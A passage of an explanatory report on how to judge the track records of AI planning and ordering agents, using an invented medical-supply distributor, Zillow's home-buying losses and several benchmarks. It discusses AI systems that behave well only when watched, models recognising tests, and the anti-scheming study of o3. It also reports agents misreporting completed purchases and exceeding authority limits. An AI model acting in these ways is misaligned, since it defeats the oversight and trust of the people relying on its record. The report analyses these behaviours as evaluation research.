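A replay lets the distributor test every system on the same weeks as often as it likes, which matters because language models can give different answers to the same question. In Wang's benchmark, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. More runs give a better estimate of how a model behaves in that history, but they do not test it on a different one.

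Replays also need a test for leaks. Wang's software replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and checks that what the agent saw up to that day stays the same. When he planted leaks, the check initially missed all 12 one-day leaks in the 2026 runs because it examined fixed dates on which the agents made no decisions. After he moved it to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods.

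The distributor can combine the two methods by replaying old weeks to discard weak systems and find errors, then freezing the version of the best system and running it in shadow operation on new weeks. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the weeks before the change are a record of a different system. Live trials do not prevent selection either, since a vendor can start ten and publicise one.

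### What a record should disclose

Published studies of trading agents rarely provide enough information to rule out these faults. Xu and colleagues examined 18 of them for six threats, and none fully reported when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, how much trading cost, or how they selected the final version. Of the 16 studies for which model memory was relevant, 11 did not mention it. Four studies gave adequate results for separate market periods according to the review's text, but six did according to its table. FinMem, one of the agents in *Profit Mirage*, used whichever risk setting earned the most during the test.

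*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found better reporting. Of 80 studies, 50 reported splitting their data by time, 47 reported trading costs and 48 addressed the omission of failed companies. Xu and colleagues used a different standard, requiring complete reporting for every relevant experiment, and chose their 18 studies by hand. Incomplete reporting does not prove that a result is wrong, but it leaves a buyer unable to tell whether it is.

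Disclosure is useful only if the buyer can check it, and an AI agent may write a convincing report that nobody can reproduce. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents and a model without tools to build and backtest an investment strategy for a simulated client. The client accepted the work in 35 of 150 sessions, but all 35 failed at least one automatic check. In 29, the agent had not supplied the trades or prices needed to recalculate the returns. In 15, it had used data from after the permitted date or made trades before the signal for them. A language model acting as judge would have approved 17 of the 35.

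A limit of five minutes per turn cut off 70% of the agents' turns, which may explain some of the missing files. Even so, two financial experts attributed 53 of 60 sampled failures to the agents rather than to the test. An agent that kept notes on its mistakes passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts per task. Its failures became less frequent on most tasks, so it probably learned something, but stopping at the first success also selects the best of many trials.

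For the distributor, these faults lead to a list of things to request from a vendor before relying on its record.

| What the vendor provides | What the distributor can find out |
|---|---|
| Every version tried, including abandoned ones, with its results | How good the best would look by luck |
| The exact model version and its training cutoff | Which weeks the model cannot have read about |
| The time when each input became available and each decision was final | Whether any decision used later information |
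| The rule for choosing products and customers, and the date of that choice | Whether the vendor left out the failures |
| Results of all repeated runs | How much the result varies by chance |
| Every order, with stock, prices and costs | Whether the savings are correct, and whether a simple rule with the same stock would match them |

The vendor has to start this log before it begins its search, because nobody can reliably reconstruct unrecorded trials afterwards. Without the log, the distributor can still use the backtest to decide whether the system is worth testing, but should base any decision to give it authority on its results in new weeks.

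## When conditions or behaviour change

Even a record from new weeks, free of leaks and selection, describes only the conditions in which it was collected. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which an organisation relies on the record. If the distributor tests an AI system in a quiet year and gives it authority just before a port strike, an accurate record can still lead to a bad decision.

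### Four kinds of shift

The mix of cases can change even if the system handles each kind of case as well as before. For example, an ordering system that does badly during port strikes will save less if strikes become more common. A distributor using the system can correct its estimate of the savings by reweighting the old results, if it recorded them separately for weeks with and without strikes.

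Reweighting doesn't help when the link between a signal and an outcome changes. Suppose the system predicts demand for saline from hospitals' operating schedules, at one case for every five operations. If surgeons adopt a guideline that halves the fluid they give, 500 operations will need 50 cases instead of 100. The schedule looks normal, so the system still orders 100, and the old record contains no weeks under the new guideline to reweight. Similarly, many investors held bonds in 2022 because bonds had tended to rise when shares fell, but that year both fell sharply.

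The system's own decisions can also change the world it predicts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose the distributor's old invoices show suppliers cutting prices by 10% in the last week of each quarter to meet their sales targets. An AI system that learns this will delay its purchases until then. Suppliers who notice have no reason to cut prices, since they know the order is coming anyway.

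Finally, the system itself can change when the vendor replaces the model, an employee edits the prompt or a developer connects a new tool. For example, if an employee adds an instruction to avoid waste after some gloves expire, the system might also reduce the saline reserve.

### Calm and disrupted weeks

Suppose the distributor's AI system saves 3,000 dollars in a calm week and loses 17,000 in a disrupted one, when a port is closed or a supplier is rationing its customers. These losses are ordinary extra costs, separate from the 5-million-dollar supply failure. If q is the share of disrupted weeks, the average saving is

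3,000 × (1 − q) − 17,000 × q = 3,000 − 20,000 × q

With 5% of weeks disrupted, this gives the average of 2,000 dollars used in earlier examples. The next table compares the system with a more cautious one, which saves 1,000 dollars in a calm week and loses 3,000 in a disrupted week.

| Share of disrupted weeks | AI system's average saving | Cautious rival's average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 dollars | 800 dollars |
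| 10% | 1,000 dollars | 600 dollars |
| 15% | 0 dollars | 400 dollars |
| 20% | −1,000 dollars | 200 dollars |

If more than 12.5% of weeks are disrupted, the rival is better. A distributor that knows only the two averages from a year with 5% disruption can't work this out, but one that has the results for each condition can recalculate the averages for any share of disruption it expects. It should define a disrupted week before it looks at the results, for example by whether a main port was closed on Monday morning. Otherwise, someone defending the system could label every losing week as disrupted.

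Results by condition are also useful if the distributor can recognise a disruption in advance, because it can then go back to the reorder rule for that week. With 20% of weeks disrupted, switching back in every disrupted week would turn the average loss of 1,000 dollars into an average saving of 2,400 dollars. If the distributor recognised only half of the disrupted weeks, it would still save an average of 700 dollars.

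Disrupted weeks are rare in the record, so the losses in them are hard to estimate. If 5% of weeks are disrupted, a one-year trial has a 7% chance of containing none, in which case the system will appear to save 3,000 dollars a week. A three-year trial would contain about eight. If savings within each condition have a standard deviation of 9,000 dollars, eight weeks are only enough to estimate the average loss in a disrupted week as between about 9,500 and 24,500 dollars. The break-even share of disrupted weeks could then be anywhere from 11% to 24%.

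### Inventory planners under changing demand

In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) tested inventory planners under several demand conditions in a simulated supply chain. Each simulation lasted 30 periods, and most planners had to order for every link in the chain, from raw materials to a shop. The table gives profit as a percentage of what a reference planner would earn if given future demand in advance. The reference is only approximate in the last column, because future demand there depends on the planner's own decisions.

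| Planner | Steady demand | Changing demand | Demand that falls after shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder rule | 86% | 51% | 61% |
| Network trained to imitate an expert planner | 95% | 33% | 59% |
| Network trained by trial and error on varied demand | 74% | 77% | 71% |
| Optimiser that estimates demand from past orders | 92% | 61% | 58% |
| Optimiser that knows the average future demand | 97% | 99% | 89% |
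| Small language model that sets a rule's parameters | 77% | 54% | 58% |

The imitating network beats the reorder rule by nine points when demand is steady and loses to it by 18 when demand changes. A distributor that tested the network only in steady conditions would replace its rule with something worse. The network did badly mainly with trends, seasons and sudden jumps in demand, but it performed well on a volatile sales history from Walmart.

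The two optimisers use the same method, so the gap between 61% and 99% comes from the demand information each is given. No real distributor knows average future demand for certain, so 99% is a ceiling rather than a realistic target. Still, the gap suggests that a planner that fails when demand changes may need a better forecast more than a better way of choosing orders.

The last column covers the third kind of shift, in which decisions affect the world. After each period with a shortage, average demand falls by 10%, and after each period without one it rises by 1%. Recovering from one shortage therefore takes about 11 periods without another. Barati and Hu calculate that a planner must avoid shortages in at least 91.4% of periods to keep demand from declining over time. If the distributor's hospitals behaved this way, running short one week in five would roughly halve demand within a year,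 and a test that replays old demand would not show the drop.

Barati and Hu chose these percentages for the simulation rather than measuring them in a real market. They simulated only one product, and they trained many of the networks only once, so another training run could change the ranking. Their language model has 1.5 billion parameters and chooses its settings once per simulation, so its scores are a poor guide to large models in 2026. The reversal between steady and changing demand is the more useful finding.

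### Zillow's home-buying programme

The failure of Zillow Offers in 2021 is often attributed to a shift in the market. Through this programme, Zillow, an American property website, bought homes, repaired them and resold them, using algorithms to help set prices. On an earnings call that November, Zillow (2021) explained that this required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It had aimed to keep its average return within 2% of break-even. The return was 5.76% in the second quarter, and Zillow expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

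In its announcement the same day, Zillow (2021) said it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also wrote down the value of its homes by 304 million dollars, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that inventory had grown from 491 million dollars to 3.76 billion in the first nine months of 2021. According to Michigan Public (2021), the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

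Zillow's explanation was that prices had started to behave differently. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said on the call that prices had at first risen faster than the company's forecasting process could follow, so Zillow decided to buy more quickly. Price growth then slowed sharply, and forecasts that had been too low became too high. Recent growth no longer predicted the next few months as it had before, which is a change in the link between a signal and an outcome.

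But the market did not collapse. Parker said prices were still rising, and Zillow (2022) reported in February that homes had sold for more than it had forecast in November. It wrote down another 93 million dollars in the fourth quarter, less than the 240 to 265 million it had predicted. Even so, before interest, it lost an average of 24,738 dollars, or 6.19%, on each home it sold that quarter.

Investors who sued the company give another reason. *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes their allegation that Zillow was missing its buying targets and responded with "Project Ketchup". They allege that between about June and August 2021 it raised its offers to an average of 4% to 8% above the prices indicated by its algorithm and its analysts. They say Zillow then tried to save money on repairs, contractors began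 refusing the work, and unsold homes piled up. The same court's later order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024) describes increases of up to 7%.

A rough calculation suggests that if Zillow had not paid an extra 4% to 8% for each home, its fourth-quarter return would have been between about −2.2% and 1.8%, close to its target range. This assumes that Zillow had paid the average increase for every home it sold that quarter, and that the owner would have accepted less. Some owners would have refused, so Zillow would have bought fewer homes.

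These are allegations, which the court had to treat as true in 2022 when deciding whether the case could proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court let the investors continue as a group. Zillow was still contesting the case before the Supreme Court in June 2026 (Zillow, 2026).

The two explanations are compatible. The investors also allege that Zillow had concluded its algorithm was underestimating price growth, so higher offers may have seemed like a reasonable correction while prices were rising quickly. In the terms used for the distributor, the higher offers were upward overrides of a baseline. Slower growth probably explains why the losses appeared when they did. If the allegations are right, the higher offers explain much of the losses' size. Separating the two effects would require the algorithm's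 price, the amount added and the resale price for each home.

According to the investors, Zillow also changed its system while the market was changing. It started making some initial offers without a pricing expert in February 2021 and updated its valuation algorithm in June. Raising offers can also change which homes a company buys, because owners are more likely to accept a price that is too high. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so this selection effect could have been large.

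Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but not the problem of how much capital it would have to risk. It believed the programme needed to be far larger to make money consistently. By his account, errors that were tolerable in a small programme became unacceptable at ten or twenty times the size.

### Wider authority brings different decisions

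When an organisation gives a system more authority after a good record, the decisions the system makes also change. Suppose the distributor's system finds a supplier whose saline is 2 dollars a case cheaper than usual, but each thousand cases ordered adds 50 cents to the price of every case. An order of 1,000 cases saves 1,500 dollars. At the same saving per case, 6,000 cases would save 9,000 dollars, but the larger order would cost 6,000 dollars more than buying from the usual supplier.

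A system's record also depends on the limits it worked under. If the distributor lets the system change any order by up to a third and sends larger changes to a buyer, the record contains no large changes that the system made alone. Before raising the limit, the distributor should score the large changes the system proposed, including those the buyer rejected.

New customers or warehouses can change conditions even if order sizes stay the same. Barati and Hu trained one planner on a network of nine sites and then moved it to four unfamiliar networks. There, it earned 41% to 84% of the profit that a simple rule earned, and it did not reliably send stock to new retail sites.

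Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may create situations its principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. So even a principal who would trust the agent with every problem of her own could be right not to delegate, if the agent would face worse ones.

### Clean records that leave the odds unchanged

So far, the system has been doing its best in changing conditions. A system could also behave well only in some conditions, such as when the stakes are low or when someone is watching. A record from those conditions can't distinguish it from a sound system. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

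odds after the record = odds before × P(record if sound) / P(record if conditional)

Suppose the distributor thinks there is a 1% chance that its system is conditional in this way, or odds of 99 to 1 that it is sound. It then observes 260 weeks without a supply failure, all with low stakes. If sound and conditional systems would each produce such a record 90% of the time, the odds remain 99 to 1 (99 × 0.9 / 0.9). If the distributor now grants authority over decisions where a conditional system would cause a supply failure, the expected loss is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. This equals 25 weeks of average savings, and another five years without a failure at low stakes would not reduce the expected loss.

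The same record does help rule out a careless system, because it raises the odds against a system that fails ten times as often by a factor of about 2.6.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then, so they did as well on the test as cars that always applied them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that they were higher than in the test. An AI system might also behave differently at high stakes without any hidden motive, for example because it saw few large orders in training.

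One objection is that this argument could justify distrusting anyone, since an employee with a perfect record might also be waiting for a chance to steal. The arithmetic is the same, but employers know roughly how often employees steal, and an employee who steals risks prison. There is much less experience with AI systems, so the initial 1% is harder to defend against claims that it is too high or too low. Although the argument doesn't show that conditional systems are common, it does show that evidence about them has to come from something other than a longer record of the same kind.

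Clean test results do raise the odds that a system is sound if a conditional system would sometimes mistake a test for real use. Suppose a conditional system would misbehave in 1 test in 100, independently each time, and a sound system would always pass. The conditional system would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 clean results would raise the odds from 99:1 to about 2,000:1. If the conditional system recognised every test, those results would add no evidence. A few realistic tests can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of obvious ones.

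### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, so an ordering agent may be more likely than a chatbot to recognise that it is being tested.

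A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and even if it does, it may not act differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made such awareness more likely, and more common when they made it less likely. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

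A change in behaviour may not mean that the model was hiding its real aims. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to such inferences. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with earlier claims that apes had learned human language, and criticise both for relying on anecdotes and reading human traits into behaviour. A model that writes "this may be a test" could be repeating a common phrase from its training data. Its written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the action. Misbehaviour in an obvious test is also ambiguous, since the model may treat the scenario as fiction in which nobody can be hurt.

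These objections weaken claims about intent but not the argument about the odds, which depends only on whether behaviour differs between tests and real use. The distributor can check this by giving the system the same 300 ordering problems twice, once labelled as a trial and once as live. If none of the orders differ, the rate of difference for such problems is probably below 1%. This checks only the effect of the label, and other clues could also reveal a test. In ordinary shadow operation, for example, the system could detect that its orders never arrive. A simulated stock count would hide that clue, but the system might still detect the test from the lack of supplier replies.

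### Detecting a shift

Monitoring conditions can reveal some shifts much sooner than monitoring savings. Suppose the distributor raises an alarm whenever at least three of the 13 weeks in a quarter are disrupted. At the old disruption rate of 5%, about 2.5% of quarters would produce a false alarm. If the rate rises to 20%, the chance of an alarm in the first full quarter is 50%. The same change would lower average savings from 2,000 dollars to −1,000, but detecting it from savings alone would typically take well over a year.

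But this kind of alarm responds only to changes in the mix of cases. If surgeons start using less saline, the operating schedules look the same, so the distributor also has to compare forecasts with actual demand. Reactions to the system's own decisions may take months to appear. Monitoring low-stakes orders can't reveal that a system would behave badly when the stakes are high, because nothing in those orders changes.

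Stress tests can fill part of the gap. Simulating 100 disrupted weeks would give a better estimate of the average loss in such a week, but not of how often such weeks occur, and the distributor would have to guess how suppliers and hospitals would react to the system's orders. The model may also detect that a high-stakes scenario is a test because it is so dramatic. Failing a stress test is still a strong reason to withhold authority, but these limits make passing a weaker reason to grant it.

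If the distributor can't tell whether a system is conditional, it can still limit what the system can do. Fudenberg and Liang's limits for an AI system with unknown aims restrict how bad the worst result can be, whatever the system's record.

### Requalification after a model update

When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the distributor needs to know how much of the old record still applies. Ignoring the change is risky, but starting over would require another three-year trial, and the next update would probably arrive before it ended.

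Comparing the new version with the old one takes less work. The distributor runs both on 2,600 orders from the past year and looks at the orders where their choices differ. If they differ on 52 orders, and the new version's choice costs an average of 500 dollars more on each, the update costs 26,000 dollars a year. That is 500 dollars a week, a quarter of the system's average saving. The distributor should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 45 orders, the 52 differences between versions may be mostly due to chance.

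Because the two versions usually agree, the weekly difference between their costs varies much less than the difference between either version and the reorder rule. If the standard deviation is 2,000 dollars between versions and 10,000 dollars against the rule, 25 weeks are enough to show that the new version saves at most 1,000 dollars a week less than the old one, assuming they perform equally well. Detecting a difference of that size against the reorder rule would take about 620 weeks. However, any error in the old version's record carries over to the assessment of the new one, and a series of updates that each lose a little could eliminate the whole saving. The distributor should therefore also compare each new version with the first one it approved.

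The new model's training data may also cover last year's shortages, so the distributor should test it on weeks after its training cutoff, or run it in shadow operation while the old version keeps placing the orders.

If two versions of the model place the same orders in ordinary weeks, that is weak evidence that they would respond similarly to an emergency such as a factory fire. The distributor should therefore repeat its simulated strikes and shortages after every update, and after any change to the prompt or tools that could affect the orders. It should also repeat the comparison between trial and live labels, since a newer model may be better at recognising tests.

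Evidence about safeguards outside the model still holds after an update, provided that the new version cannot change those safeguards. For example, a reserve of saline that the system cannot use works as well after the update as before, and so does a simple program that blocks orders smaller than the reorder rule specifies.

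## How AI planners have performed so far

Tests of AI trading agents have found little evidence of skill after researchers removed the effects of leaked information and market exposure. AI systems that order inventory have done better, though how much better depends on the rule they are compared with, the number of independent cases and the range of conditions.

### InventoryBench

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems that each follow one product for about a year. In 720 problems the demand is artificial, with patterns such as trends and sudden jumps, and the other 600 use past sales of 200 products at the fashion retailer H&M. Deliveries arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four weeks in another third. In the rest they take one to three weeks, but one order in four is meant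 to vanish without notice.

The score compares a planner's profit with an ideal. Each unit sold earns a fixed margin, and each unit left at the end of a week costs something to store. The score is the total profit divided by the profit from selling every unit that customers wanted with nothing ever left over. Losses count as zero. Suppose customers want 1,000 cases over 50 weeks, the margin is 4 dollars and storage costs 1 dollar a week. A planner that sells 800 cases and has an average of 20 left over scores

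(800 × 4 − 20 × 50 × 1) / (1,000 × 4) = 0.55

The baseline is a reorder rule that estimates demand from all past weeks, orders up to a target and caps the size of each order. A language model either placed the orders alone, revised the rule's recommendation, or supplied estimates of demand and delivery times for the rule to use. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The last three columns combine scores that *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculated from the published results.

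| Method | All problems | Immediate delivery | Four-week delivery | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 |
| Model revises the rule's order | 0.538 | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 |
| Model supplies estimates to the rule | 0.501 | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 |

(Baek and colleagues give 0.218 for the last figure, but only 0.241 fits their overall average.)

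When ordering alone, the model outscores the rule overall only because it does better on problems with unreliable deliveries. On the other two thirds of the problems, the model averages 0.565 and the rule averages 0.590. The rule assumes a known delivery time and cannot detect a lost order, whereas the model can infer that a shipment will never arrive. This ability is useful, but a programmer could also add a check for overdue orders to the rule.

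The evidence on lost orders is also weaker than it appears. Liu and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses a single sequence of delivery times for all the artificial problems with unreliable delivery, and another for all the H&M ones. The 440 problems therefore contain only two delivery histories, yet Baek and colleagues treat the problems as independent when they report a margin of error of about 0.02 for each overall average. About 30% of orders were lost in the two histories, more than the intended 25%, which hurt the rule's performance.

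Leakage is harder to judge because the H&M data has been public since 2022 and the model saw dates and product descriptions. With reliable deliveries, the model scored 0.488 on H&M products when ordering alone, almost the same as the rule's 0.486, so any memory of the data didn't help it much. When the model instead supplied estimates to the rule, the score rose to 0.537. Most of that gain probably comes from knowing when people buy swimwear, though the test can't rule out memory.

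Human planners often raise forecasts too far, and the model's overrides also tended to increase stock. When a missed sale cost the same as storing a unit for a week, the rule had stock left over in 47% of weeks and the model's revised orders did in 67%. Some of the extra stock was a sensible response to lost orders, but the model also adjusted little for costs. Ordering alone, it had stock left over in 74% of weeks when the two costs were equal and 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much, while the rule's figure rose from 47% to 60%. For the invented distributor, a missing case of saline costs 25 times as much as a surplus one, so a planner that treats saline like gloves will either store too many gloves or run short of saline.

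The results also vary between models. Revising the rule's orders raised the score by 0.093 with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.069 with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and only 0.016 with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. All three are fast, cheap models, and much stronger ones have since overtaken them.

### People working with the model

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played 187 games in total, using three H&M products. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each participant received with each product.

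| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model that revises the rule's order | 0.482 |
| The same model, with guidance from a person every four weeks | 0.464 |
| Person who sees the rule's order, the model's order and its reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw the model's advice and made the final decision did better than both the model alone and people with only the rule. Participants who occasionally guided the model did no better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses, so they could not have chosen a favourable comparison afterwards.

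Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without the model to check whether the average had risen only because weak players copied the model while strong ones ignored it. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. One reason is that people sometimes spotted a lost order that the model had missed.

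For the distributor, this is limited evidence for letting the system propose orders and having a buyer approve them. The game had only three products, each with a single demand history no matter how many people played it. Participants also played voluntarily, with no effect on their grades, and handled one product at a time. A buyer with 70 seconds for each of 50 orders has less chance to read the model's reasons, and a stronger model might leave her less to correct.

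### Rules that a model helps to design

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com used a language model only before the simulated year began. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a seasonal demand curve for each H&M product from its description and proposed changes to the ordering policy for unreliable deliveries. Ordinary software then placed every order. This system, SabreAgent, scored 0.631 on InventoryBench, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method. A planner that knew all future demand and deliveries would score 0.866, so SabreAgent's score was about 73% of the maximum.

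Most of the gain came from the forecasting and ordering software that Liu and colleagues designed themselves, which scored 0.618. The language model's contributions added only 0.014. When Gemini 3 Flash revised the original rule's orders in the earlier results, it scored 0.093 above that rule but 0.080 below a better rule that used no language model. Even a fixed stock target for each product, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.589, more than any of the ten methods that Baek and colleagues published.

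SabreAgent's own score may be slightly inflated. Liu and colleagues tested 52 changes proposed by the model on freshly generated problems and kept one, which is a reasonable guard against selection. But they disclose that they chose part of a formula after seeing benchmark results, and that they told the model unreliable delivery was the weak point. The software also exploits features of the benchmark that the distributor can't count on. For example, placing an order costs nothing, and the planner gets full demand data even when stock has run out.

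They also tried letting the model make weekly adjustments again, within bounds, on 124 of the problems. This lowered the score by 0.030 for H&M products with four-week delivery and raised it by 0.010 with unreliable delivery. The changes in the other four groups were within the range of chance, and with six comparisons, the small gain could be luck too. This model's overrides therefore added little or nothing to a good baseline.

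Stronger models can write good rules for ordering inventory if someone specifies the problem exactly. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model received a mathematical description of a class of problems and had to write a program before seeing the test cases. On 32 of 34 inventory problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs matched to within 0.1%, or beat, the best method in the papers that supplied the problems. On the 19 problems with fixed delivery times, its program's inventory costs were on average 1.3% lower than those of the best such method. Models released a few months earlier did much worse.

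Baek can't rule out that the models had seen the problems or their solutions in training, although she partly addressed this by testing the programs on new cases. The programs mostly adapted known ordering rules. When she described a class of queueing problems too broadly, the resulting program performed badly on some problems in that class. The inventory problems also give the probability of each level of demand, which no distributor knows.

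Like any fixed rule, a program of this kind has no planning discretion, and the distributor can inspect it, freeze it and run it on thousands of simulated weeks. Giving an AI system discretion is worthwhile only if the system handles something that the program can't, such as a hospital's email about closing its operating theatres. None of these tests includes such messages, so they leave out the situation in which an AI system would have the best reason to depart from a rule.

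### A supply chain that reacts

In InventoryBench, an order never affects later demand or suppliers' behaviour. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with more feedback, based on the Beer Game, a decades-old management exercise. A retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order from the next company in the chain. An AI agent played the retailer, and fixed formulas controlled the others. Orders took a week to reach a supplier, and goods took two weeks to arrive. Customers wanted 100 units in the first week and 400 a week after that.

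Each unit in stock cost 0.5 a week and each missing unit cost 1. Yang and colleagues tested several ways of organising the agent, such as giving it a memory or having copies of the model debate, and added up these costs over 25 weeks.

| Model | Agent designs tested | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 19,400 | 56,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 30,900 | 54,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 29,900 | 46,700 |
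| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 19,900 | 46,700 |

The design mattered at least as much as the model, and no design was reliably best. Having copies of the model discuss each order gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test used a single demand history. Five of the seven designs based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro all cost 46,700, which suggests that they placed the same orders or failed in the same way.

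The published comparisons are only between agents, so these figures can't show whether any agent played well. The distributor would want to know what costs a simple reorder rule or an experienced buyer would have incurred in the retailer's place. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that AI agents are ready for autonomous use in high-stakes decisions.

### Anthropic's shop

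Simulations leave out customers who haggle, lie or ask for something illegal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. In the first phase, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money over time. It gave discounts indiscriminately, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

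The second phase went better. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had also given the agent customer records, a web browser, a display of what it had paid for each item, and new instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Two more agents joined it, one as a manager and one to sell custom clothing. Employees were also growing tired of pressing it for discounts.

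Any of these changes could have improved the results, so it's unclear how much the better model contributed. Anthropic believes that making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes, and that the AI manager may have done more harm than good. After Anthropic added the manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. To separate the effects, Anthropic could have run the old model with the new tools and instructions, and the new model with the old ones. A full comparison would need all eight combinations of old and new model, tools and instructions, each tested in a similar shop. The distributor would face the same problem if it rewrote its system's instructions in the same week that the vendor replaced the model.

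People also corrected some of the agent's mistakes. It could not make payments itself and had to check with a person before buying anything. The agent and its AI manager were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In Azevedo's terms, the shop's profits reflect a corrected success rate and overstate what the agent would have achieved alone. The agent was also not compared with a simple rule, such as charging a fixed margin over cost.

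Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of larger businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said he doubted that people could do much better than the vending-machine agent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no sales or profit figures, and his company has an interest in the claim. He also said that the agents do better in simpler businesses, and that the café and the shop are messier than the vending machine.

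In a test with about 25 journalists, another of the company's agents had to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter asking it to treat a request as officially approved. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time, so a record of deliveries would show a success, but one late lorry would have made it a failure. The distributor orders 50 products a week, so good results on one product at a time, as in InventoryBench, may not carry over to its work.

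### Forecasting skill and planning

Forecasting contests on ForecastBench and Metaculus score AI systems and people on questions about events that have not happened yet, so the outcomes can't be in the systems' training data. A system that beats expert forecasters in these contests has shown that it can assign good probabilities to questions someone else has chosen.

A planner also has to decide which questions to ask. Being able to judge whether last week's saline order is lost doesn't help if nobody thinks to ask. A large order can also change the market, whereas a forecast in a contest rarely changes the event it predicts. And contests usually give each question similar weight, but the distributor loses far more by overlooking one saline shortage than by misjudging demand for gloves many times.

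On InventoryBench with four-week delivery, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.442 when it supplied estimates to the ordering rule but only 0.346 when it placed the orders itself. Much of its weakness therefore lay in turning estimates into orders, which requires tracking goods already on their way. When delivery was unreliable, it scored higher placing the orders itself, because the rule didn't account for lost orders and a good demand forecast therefore helped little. Yang and colleagues similarly found that agents that did well on questions about business and finance did not always do well in the simulations.

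A strong forecasting record is therefore a good reason for the distributor to use the system's forecasts in its reorder rule, but it doesn't show that the system should choose the orders.

### Keeping within authority

A system can plan well and still exceed its authority. Suppose the distributor's system is allowed to change an order by at most a third, but it doubles one and saves $4,000. This would appear as a success in a record of savings, so the distributor needs a separate record of breaches.

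*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether AI agents ask before acting when they should, using 156 short scenarios involving files, messages, purchases and similar tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. Moving a file to the bin is within the request, but deleting it permanently probably requires permission. Each model could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

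All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The models carrying out a task also had to work out the action themselves, and nobody mentioned permission, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. Still, an organisation that only asks a system what it would do may overestimate how cautiously it will act.

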